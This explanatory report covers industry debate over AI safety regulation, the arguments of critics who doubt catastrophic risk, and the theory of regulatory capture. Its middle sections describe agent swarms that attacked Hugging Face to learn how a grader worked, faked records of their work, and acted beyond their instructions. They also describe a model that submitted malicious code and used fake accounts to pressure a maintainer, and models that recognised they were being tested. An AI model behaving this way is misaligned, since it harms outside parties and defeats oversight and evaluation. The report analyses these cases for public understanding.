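# Technology investors and executives on AI safety advocacy and regulation: their arguments and the evidence

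## Who in the technology industry is arguing about AI safety, and over what?

Since 2023, technology investors and executives have argued in public over whether advanced artificial intelligence could do severe harm, and over what governments should do about it. Most of them have a financial stake in the answer. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI run frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, and both now ask governments to regulate such companies. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that these models run on, wants no new AI laws. Marc Andreessen, who invests in start-ups, has campaigned against AI regulation since 2023.

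Researchers, nonprofits and companies engage in AI safety advocacy, which means arguing publicly or lobbying for measures to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Critics often call the advocates "doomers", a mostly hostile label for people who think AI may cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Accelerationists believe that faster technological development is best and that attempts to slow it do harm. These labels describe people poorly. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) told readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant both a belief in inevitable doom and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. Eight months later, he wrote that his own company's warnings had drawn the same accusation.

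### The harms people fear

In that later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) names three dangers: the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, the loss of control over AI systems, and serious economic disruption.

Misuse occurs when a model does what a user with harmful aims asks, such as helping a criminal break into a hospital's computers or a group make a biological weapon. Protection depends largely on the safeguards that the developer builds in. Safety advocates therefore worry about open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, because anyone can then run or modify the model and remove its safeguards.

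Loss of control starts with misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, and it can happen without a malicious user. In the example that most alarmed Amodei, from July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Nobody had asked them to attack it, and they also tried to hack into the software that graded their performance. Amodei concedes that the incident hurt no one and did little economic damage, but he fears that a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. This forecast depends on how fast capabilities grow.

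Economic disruption is the most ordinary of these harms. It can happen even when AI systems work as designed, if they take over people's work faster than people can find other work. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour would do little to prevent it.

Opponents of regulation point to the harm it can do by delaying or preventing AI's benefits. At a Federal Reserve conference in November 2026, Andreessen warned that regulation could limit AI's economic impact (Brown, 2026, *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*). Amodei agrees that delay does harm. His father died of a disease for which a cure arrived only a few years later. The two men disagree about how much harm delay does and what it achieves.

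### The policies in dispute

A transparency law makes the developer of a frontier model publish a safety plan and report incidents, but lets it release the model when it likes. Licensing requires a government body to approve the model before release or, in stricter versions, before training begins. Liability rules let the developer release the model, but make it pay if the model harms someone and a court finds the developer responsible. Supporters of this approach expect the threat of paying damages to make companies careful beforehand. Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, relies on this mechanism when he argues that AI companies already face "significant liability", as Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*.

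Preemption determines which government makes the rules, because a preemptive federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Whether that makes anyone safer depends on what the federal law puts in their place, so a person can favour both preemption and strict safety rules, or use preemption to get rid of rules altogether.

Other proposals deal with speed. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Amodei describes it as giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming that they have. Altman expects progress under pacing to stay rapid, but "slower than it otherwise could be". A pause stops development for a time. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to force one and to make the most advanced AI illegal, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei disagrees, calling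 stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

### From 2014 to the split of September 2026

- October 2014: Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. A year later he helped to found OpenAI.
- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. Musk signed it.
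- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction.
- June 2023: Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay against such fears.
- 2024: California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.
- January 2025: the venture investor David Sacks took up his post as President Trump's White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He has since left it and co-chairs the president's council on science and technology.
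- July 2026: 1,134 employees of AI labs signed a letter asking the US government to build the means to pace development.
- September 2026: the heads of several frontier developers called for a slower pace, and Zuckerberg and Huang publicly refused.

The May 2023 statement is still the clearest record of who in the industry was willing to warn of extinction from AI. Its signers declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* reported more than 350 signers. The list in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* includes Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott, two co-founders of Musk's company xAI, and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the start-up Inflection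 AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, also signed. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them and led AI research at Meta, did not, according to IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023). *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted the absence of Meta's executives.

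The signers agreed on very little beyond that sentence. It doesn't give a probability, propose a law or mention the speed of AI development, and leaving out speed made it easier to sign. Two months earlier, Altman had criticised the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) pointed out that the new text was no more nuanced but had dropped the call for a pause. The statement is therefore good evidence that these executives took the danger seriously in 2023, or wanted to appear to, but it is no evidence that they wanted a slowdown.

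Three years later several of them asked for one on the same day, Saturday, 12 September 2026. In Berkowitz's timeline, Amodei published his essay on pacing at 10 a.m. Washington time, and an hour later Musk quoted it with the words "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct though the details needed work. Sacks responded that night by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the whole thing was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning regulation that an industry shapes to serve itself or its largest firms.

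President Trump opposed the slowdown the next day, telling reporters that "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Within the week, Zuckerberg had argued that market forces and competition would push companies to make their models safe. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, describes his position as close to that of Huang, who has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can".

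The two groups met at a White House lunch on 29 September, where the executives agreed to sign a voluntary statement of safety principles. Zuckerberg had drafted it and Huang had helped win the labs over, according to press reports collected by Stan (2026) in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House*. Huang and others then questioned Amodei about his public warnings, and Amodei replied that it was important to be honest. VandeHei and Allen (2026) observe in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

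### Where twelve prominent figures stand

LeCun and the investor Peter Thiel had stated their positions before the split. LeCun told The Wall Street Journal in October 2024 that talk of AI as a threat to humanity was "complete B.S." Thiel worries more about the people who issue the warnings. He suggested in a New York Times interview in June 2025 that constant talk of existential risk could help a tyrannical world government come to power.

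Andreessen has a stake through Meta as well as through his own firm. Masnick and Bode, who write for the technology blog Techdirt, point out that he has sat on Meta's board for years. His firm, meanwhile, presents itself as the champion of start-ups. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) call bad government policy the greatest threat to these companies.

| Person | Role and business | Stated position, with date | Source |
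|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | Co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; Meta director | Regulation could limit AI's economic impact (Nov 2026) | Brown |
| David Sacks | Venture investor; co-chair of the president's science and technology council | Amodei's plan is "regulatory capture" and start-ups could not afford it (Nov 2026) | VandeHei and Allen |
| Jensen Huang | Chief executive of Nvidia, which sells AI chips | Market forces suffice; no new laws (Sept 2026) | Huamani |
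| Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive of Meta, which builds AI models | Each lab should set its own safe pace (Sept 2026) | Huamani |
| Yann LeCun | Founder of the start-up AMI Labs; formerly at Meta | Dismisses the threat to humanity (Oct 2024) | The Wall Street Journal |
| Peter Thiel | Co-founder of Palantir and of the investment firm Founders Fund | Fears the political use of risk warnings (June 2025) | The New York Times |
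| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic, which sells the Claude models | Binding law, outside evaluators and speed limits, but no pause (Nov 2026) | Amodei |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT | Limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people (Nov 2026) | OpenAI |
| Elon Musk | Chief executive of SpaceX, whose AI division was formerly xAI | Backs pacing (Sept 2026) | Berkowitz |
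| Demis Hassabis | Chair of Google DeepMind; chief scientist of Alphabet | Backs a global pact to keep humans in control of AI (Nov 2026) | VandeHei and Allen |
| Satya Nadella | Chief executive of Microsoft, which sells AI services | Welcomes "deliberate pacing", but not under a handful of labs (Sept 2026) | Huamani |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Chief executive of Microsoft AI | "No path forward without regulation" (Dec 2026) | VandeHei and Allen |

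### More than two camps

The people in the table disagree about whether the risk of catastrophe from AI is real, whether the state should act on it, and whether development should slow. Someone can answer yes to one of these questions and no to another, so they do not divide simply into those who fear AI and those who do not.

Amodei now says yes to all of them, but he did not always. In 2023 he signed the extinction statement and testified to the Senate in favour of regulation, yet he writes that a slowdown "made little sense back then". He argues that the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from extra months with them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

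Musk believes AI is dangerous and supports slower development, but he doubts the government's ability to vet models. In a summer 2026 interview, he said officials without deep technical knowledge would struggle to judge whether a model was fit for release, and proposed giving competitors a week or two to test each other's models instead. He had supported California's bill in 2024, so his doubts are about this one role for government, not regulation in general.

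Huang, by contrast, has largely dismissed the people who warn of existential risk, and he opposes both new laws and a coordinated slowdown. He argues against legislation on the grounds that customers will not buy unsafe products and that each company should hold back a model until it is confident in it. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous could also accept this argument.

Sacks's dare also raises the distinction between voluntary and legally required slowdowns. Anthropic has since delayed the start of training on its next model by six weeks, but Amodei holds that voluntary steps will not be enough: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

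Even the executives who want both regulation and a slower pace would limit different things. Amodei's latest proposal includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. The wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their more capable successors. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) can be relative to the humans who have to control it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Altman has also called for an agreement between the US and Chinese governments, according to *Tech leaders take opposing positions on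 AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026). Hassabis has proposed a standards body to test frontier models, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers police themselves. He expects that the industry would have to pay for it, because the testing would take scarce engineers and a lot of computing power.

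## Do the critics have good reasons to doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe?

Andreessen, LeCun and Sacks object to safety laws, and they have also argued that the disaster those laws are meant to prevent is unlikely or impossible. So has Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the research team Google Brain and now runs a fund that starts AI companies. If they are right, there is little point in arguing over licensing or pacing.

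Nearly all of the critics' arguments concern loss of control. Andreessen agrees that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things, and he would address this with existing criminal law and defensive uses of AI. Even if every argument below were correct, the danger of misuse would remain.

### The reasoning that the critics reject

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues lay out the usual case for expecting humans to lose control of AI. Most of them are academic philosophers, and Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter.

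The case that AI could cause a catastrophe starts from the difficulty of saying exactly what we want. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then found that he couldn't eat. A powerful AI system could follow its instructions just as literally. Whatever its final goal, it will be helped by intermediate goals such as staying switched on, gathering resources and keeping its final goal unchanged. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. The system may then learn to improve itself, with each improvement making the next one easier, until it passes human ability. When people notice that it is not doing what they meant and try to correct it, it resists, because it cannot reach its goal if it is switched off. By then it plans and persuades so much better than people do that they cannot regain control.

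Each of these five steps is only possible or likely, and the conclusion requires all of them. Someone who gives each step a 70% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, gets about 17% for all five, and someone who gives each step 50% gets about 3%. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median answer was a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. A critic can defeat the argument by ruling out any one step, but showing that a step is less likely only lowers the total. Halving the probability of one step, for example, reduces 3% to 1.5%, which is still a far higher risk of disaster than anyone would accept from an airline.

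### Does AI have to be alive to have aims?

Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, attacks the idea that software could have goals at all. He calls the fear that AI will decide to kill humanity a "profound category error", which means giving a thing a property that nothing of its kind can have. His argument comes to this:

- Living things have goals of their own because evolution made them fight for survival.
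- AI is mathematics and code running on computers that people own and control. It is not alive.
- Therefore AI has no goals, and it will not come to want people dead any more than a toaster will.

The word "goal" can mean two things. It can mean something felt, like a wish or an urge, and Andreessen may well be right that software has no goals of that kind. It can also mean an outcome that a system's actions keep bringing about, even when someone blocks the obvious route. Lifeless machines, such as guided missiles, have long had goals in this sense. A system can do harm without feeling anything, just as a chess program can win without an urge to win. The reasoning that Swoboda and colleagues set out requires only goals of the second kind, and none of its steps refers to life, feeling or consciousness.

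LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a better version of the argument in Scientific American in 2019. They wrote that animals seek survival and dominance because evolution favoured the ones that did, and that intelligence does not bring those drives with it. This is a good answer to the fear of robots like those in films. It is less effective against instrumental convergence, the idea that a system would protect itself or gather resources only to finish its task, without any instinct to do so. Developers also train current models partly by rewarding success, which strengthens any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour nobody wanted.

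Andreessen also says the warnings are unscientific. He asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how we would know that we were entering a danger zone. He questions the motives of the people giving the warnings and calls some of them "bootleggers", but their motives have no bearing on what AI can do. His complaint about testability is fair against anyone who replies only that he can't prove a catastrophe won't happen. No experiment can test human extinction, and a forecaster who gives no date can always say that the disaster is still to come.

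Researchers can test the separate steps that might lead to a catastrophe. They can give a model a task that it can finish only by breaking a rule, and count how often it breaks the rule. They can try to correct the model or switch it off, and see what it does. They can also measure whether AI is speeding up AI research. If models kept getting more capable while such tests found less and less bad behaviour, and the models could not tell that they were being tested, the warnings would be much less convincing.

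### Jet engines and overpopulation on Mars

LeCun argues that today's large language models, which produce text one small piece (a "token") at a time, lack the memory, planning and understanding of the physical world that a takeover would require. In talks in 2023 he also gave a mathematical reason to be pessimistic about them. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is one in a thousand, that probability is 37% after 1,000 tokens and almost zero after 10,000.

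The formula holds only if errors are independent and the model cannot undo them, so it does not apply to a model that checks its work and fixes its mistakes. Events have also counted against LeCun's argument. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 often worked through millions of tokens, over several days, without losing track of what they were doing.

His other argument is about future systems. He expects them to have a different design, in which engineers build in the objectives along with guardrails that the system cannot override. He says engineers will make these systems safe as they made jet engines safe, through years of careful refinement. He has compared early rules against superhuman AI to regulating jet airliners in 1925, before anyone had built one.

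The date weakens the argument, because in 1926 the US Congress passed the Air Commerce Act, which required the federal government to license pilots and certify aircraft as fit to fly. Leaders of the aviation industry had pressed for the act because they thought flying could not succeed commercially without federal safety standards. Regulators were already in place when jet airliners arrived, though they could still make mistakes. The British de Havilland Comet entered service in 1952 with official approval, and two of them broke up in the air in 1954. Britain grounded the fleet, government scientists traced the failures to metal fatigue, and manufacturers elsewhere learned from the findings.

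So engineering and regulation together made aircraft safe, and nobody can say how safe engineering alone would have made them. LeCun can fairly answer that he accepts rules for products but objects to rules for research. His comparison also assumes that people will survive failures and be able to improve the design afterwards. That was true of aircraft, because a crash kills only the people on board, but it may not be true of AI if the worst failure is one from which people could not recover.

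In 2015 Ng said that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought the problem was too remote to work on usefully, and that working on it would take effort away from real problems. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Companies were already spending heavily to build human-level AI, whereas nobody was moving to Mars. Ng's judgement was reasonable for the machines of 2015, which could do little without a person directing them. But an argument that a problem is far away needs to be checked again as the years pass, and two incidents in July 2026 gave people reason to do so.

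### What the agents did to Hugging Face

In early July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program using one particular flaw. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the AI safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them free use of its models but did not pay them.

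OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Many had an impossible task. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the prescribed flaw. These agents looked for a way to make the automatic grader pass them anyway, and about 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the grader worked. Stealing the answers was a lesser motive, since within hours they had worked out how to generate the right answers themselves. The attack was unnecessary because OpenAI's grader would have accepted those answers, but the agents wrongly believed that it would also read through their work and fail them for cheating.

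This is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's argument. Hundreds of lifeless programs pursued an outcome for days, changed their methods when one failed and divided the labour among themselves. The effect on Hugging Face did not depend on whether any of them felt anything. Their instructions had told them to use only the prescribed flaw, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as out of bounds and unethical but joined in because they thought it would help the group. At least one refused, and a passage in the LessWrong edition of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* shows it calling another agent's actions malicious.

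The investigation gives more mixed support to the idea of instrumental convergence. The agents sought access and information that their tasks had not called for. At least a fifth of those in the data showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own work, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries. These were small trials, though, and the agents meant to fool the grader, not people. The evidence on self-preservation goes against the idea. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to wreck their own runs, because the results would help the others. The attack also ended without resistance from the agents. Many of them stopped at the same moment on 12 July, probably because an outside process killed them, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

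Even if a sceptic puts all this down to a badly designed test, that explanation fits the warnings rather well. People who worry about misalignment expect ordinary mistakes in training and instructions to produce behaviour that nobody intended, as happened here. The tasks were often impossible, OpenAI had turned off some cybersecurity safeguards, and one of its researchers pointed out that the company had trained agents to cooperate in certain situations. Wijk and colleagues agree that the impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating.

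The incident also bears on LeCun's hope of learning from failures. OpenAI had already had a failure that began on 26 June, when its agents took control of an internal software store. The traffic they generated caused an outage on 4 July. The company investigated, paused some of its evaluations, replaced the system and restarted on 7 July. By the evening of 8 July the agents had a new message board. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so the kind of law LeCun accepts, which covers only products, might not have applied to them.

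None of this shows that AI can take over the world, or even the internet. Amodei's forecast that a stronger swarm soon could is a guess about future capabilities, which the investigators did not test. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether the company's remedies would work. They also used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read most of the transcripts, and they cannot rule out that it misled them. One reader on LessWrong objected to OpenAI's terms and asked for the sort of access that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, gets by law. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra gives her personal view that the incident was a major warning shot and perhaps the last one we will get. The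 facts support calling it a major warning shot, but the suggestion that it may be the last is another forecast.

### The British test of Claude Mythos 5

Two weeks later the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had an incident. It had set several models a hacking challenge in a simulated network and run it 122 times. In ten of those runs, an agent acted against real people and organisations on the open internet, according to the institute's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and the other two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

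UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to an outside software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No harm resulted. The institute had left internet access on and some safety filters off to see the full extent of the models' abilities. The attack might have failed with the filters on, but nobody had asked the model to target outsiders.

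In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 often concluded that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. If it believed that, the incident would show confusion more than disregard for people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the situation in a sealed environment. The model again reasoned that its targets were simulated, and the justifications it gave were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less often. A model can evidently answer an ethical question correctly and still act against that answer during a task.

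This incident weakens the reply that machines intelligent enough to be dangerous would also understand what people value, because Mythos 5 had that understanding and still acted as it did. The incident does not show that the model had any plan beyond winning its challenge, and the institute's staff noticed the odd traffic and contained it within about an hour of finding it.

In the same replays, UK AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often. This offers LeCun some support, since it is what one would expect if engineers were learning from their mistakes. But the newer models also remarked more often that they were being tested, so the results don't show how much of the improvement would last outside a test. Andreessen's complaint about testability does have some force here, because a test loses its value when the model can recognise it. The complaint applies equally to a company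 that cites good test results as proof of safety.

### Had the takeoff failed to arrive?

Sacks made the most concrete of the critics' arguments. In August 2025, while still at the White House, he wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". His reasoning was roughly this:

- The doomers had predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and soon reach a godlike superintelligence.
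- Instead, the leading models were scoring about the same on benchmarks, and the companies kept overtaking one another.
- Therefore the rapid takeoff was not happening, and the fears that rested on it had lost their basis.

To his credit, he named something anyone could check and added that the situation might change. Part of the argument has held up, since several companies still build frontier models and none is far ahead of the others.

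But Sacks drew his conclusion too early. He wrote only four months after the release of *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of this kind, which put the takeoff in 2027. Close competition is also weak evidence about the speed of progress, since rivals can all accelerate together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined. It credits reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first of these in September 2024, so some of the acceleration had probably begun before Sacks wrote.

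The better test of his argument is whether AI has started to speed up its own development. METR's staff investigated this at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, by studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They estimate that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports their tentative view that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

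The size of the speedup is very uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. METR's central measurement, on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index, is 1.9. Other reasonable analyses give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Tasks with clear right answers are also the easiest to measure and train for, and progress on messier work may be slower.

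Anthropic and METR both had interests in the result. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Fast progress can attract investors, and it also supports Amodei's case for a slowdown. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but it needs their permission to examine their internal work. Still, the finding was not what people close to METR had expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

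Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, draws a much more alarming conclusion. She works for METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unpublished evidence. She reasons that progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power. If computing power grows at its old rate and overall progress still doubles, the algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that gives the two equal weight, the speed of discovery grows with the square root of the work done, so researchers would have to do four to nine times as much work. She raises this to about ten times because each new idea is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff have informally reported that their own speed-up is about twelve times.

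If gains of this size each speed up the next, an extrapolation that Cotra herself calls naive leads to superintelligence within a year. But doubling the pace once gives only two years of progress in one. An intelligence explosion requires the pace to keep doubling, so each generation of models must speed up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of new ideas and the shortage of computing power for experiments. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but nobody has yet observed this self-sustaining acceleration.

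Sacks's confidence therefore looks less justified now, though the takeoff he denied is still a forecast. METR also gives the critics some support. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Cotra explains that the threshold is met when AI makes progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and that expected progress counts as well as observed progress. In a securities filing in early November, which Cotra quotes, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended version on 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather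 than what it had observed in current ones.

A threshold of this kind is one answer to Andreessen's question about how we would know we were entering a danger zone, but outsiders can't check it themselves. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclose that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

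## Are safety warnings a way for AI companies to capture their regulators?

Anthropic supplies much of the evidence for its own warnings and would be subject to any law that resulted from them. Andreessen, Ng, LeCun and Sacks have each accused companies in this position of spreading fear to get rules that suit them. The theory behind the accusation is much older than the AI industry.

### What an industry wants from its regulator

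In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit", not mainly to protect the public. In his account, industries give politicians votes and money in return for benefits such as subsidies and protection from new competitors. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new long-distance airline to start up since the board's creation in 1938.

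Voters put up with this because each of them loses so little. Suppose a rule that keeps out competitors costs 100 million customers two dollars a year each and brings four established firms $50 million each. No customer will spend an afternoon fighting for two dollars, but each firm can spend millions on lobbyists and still profit. In *Law Proofing the Future*, law professor Dickinson (2026) expects AI-specific laws to favour the largest technology companies for this reason. Officials also have to learn about a new technology from the companies they are supposed to control. Dickinson would rather leave AI mostly to the general law of negligence, fraud and contract.

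Politicians can hardly tell voters that they are protecting an industry, so they need a better reason. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked on federal regulation in Washington, explained in 1983 that they find one in the moral arguments of other supporters of the same law. His example was laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists support such laws because they think Sunday drinking is wrong, which gives politicians a respectable reason to vote for them. Bootleggers support the laws because they make money when the legal shops have to close. The two groups need not meet, or even like each other.

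In this model, the Baptists may be right about drink, and the bootleggers' influence is easiest to find in the details of the rules. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, federal regulators made every new coal-fired power station install equipment to remove sulphur, even if it burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists got cleaner air, and the eastern mines that produced high-sulphur coal kept their customers. A simple limit on emissions would have served the environmentalists just as well, but it would not have protected the mines' sales.

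Andreessen applied Yandle's model to AI in a June 2023 essay for his firm, a16z. In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government let only a few approved companies sell it. He adds that anyone with a salary or a grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger too. This stretches the model, because Yandle's bootleggers profit from the law itself, and a researcher with a grant to study AI risk might lose it if a law solved the problem.

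Andreessen cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to prevent another banking crisis. He says the big banks took it over, and points out that they are now much larger than in 2008. But JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo agreed to buy troubled rivals in 2008, two years before the act. The act's strictest rules also applied only to large banks, which lobbied against many of them. The banks' growth is therefore poor evidence of what the law did. Andreessen concedes that even sincere Baptists may be right, and that "it isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives".

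### Capture, marketing and distraction

Critics often treat three accusations as one. The first is capture, that the companies want a law that favours them. The second is marketing by fear, that they want customers and investors to think their product is extraordinarily powerful. The third is distraction, that they want people to talk about extinction instead of the harm AI already does. This accusation comes mostly from researchers who study present harms. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists whether companies benefit from such talk as one of the questions that still divide the field.

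A company that used safety warnings only as marketing, to impress investors, would hope that no law followed. A company that wanted to capture its regulators would care about the wording of bills and would not need publicity. Some companies may want both, but frightening interviews are not evidence of capture, nor are lobbyists' draft bills evidence of marketing.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) rejects the charge that the warnings are marketing. According to that charge, companies warn about AI to suggest that a system smart enough to kill all humans must be smart enough for your business. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* says many of the industry's fiercest critics find the warnings self-serving because they make the companies seem more valuable and powerful.

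OpenAI's release of its text generator GPT-2 is a precedent. In February 2019 the company, where Amodei then worked, announced that it would hold back the full version for fear of misuse. Nine months later it released the full version, having found no strong evidence of misuse. The caution may well have been sincere, but it was also excellent publicity for the model, which made headlines around the world.

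### From open models to the White House

In October 2023, Ng and LeCun both accused AI companies of using safety warnings to capture regulators, and both said open models were the target. Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies would rather not compete with open-source AI and were therefore "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture, and warned that a small number of companies would end up controlling AI. In November 2025, after Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude for espionage, LeCun told a US senator alarmed by the report, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture."

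The suspicion had some basis in 2023. That May, Altman asked the Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable models. Licensing would especially burden open-weight models, because anyone can remove their safeguards. But two years later, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". He would be unlikely to say that if he were counting on licences to keep out competitors.

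The best-known exchange began with a speech by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who ran its policy work. In the written version, published in October 2025, he called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He wanted AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's fears. On 14 October Sacks, who was still at the White House, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) recorded in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" damaging start-ups.

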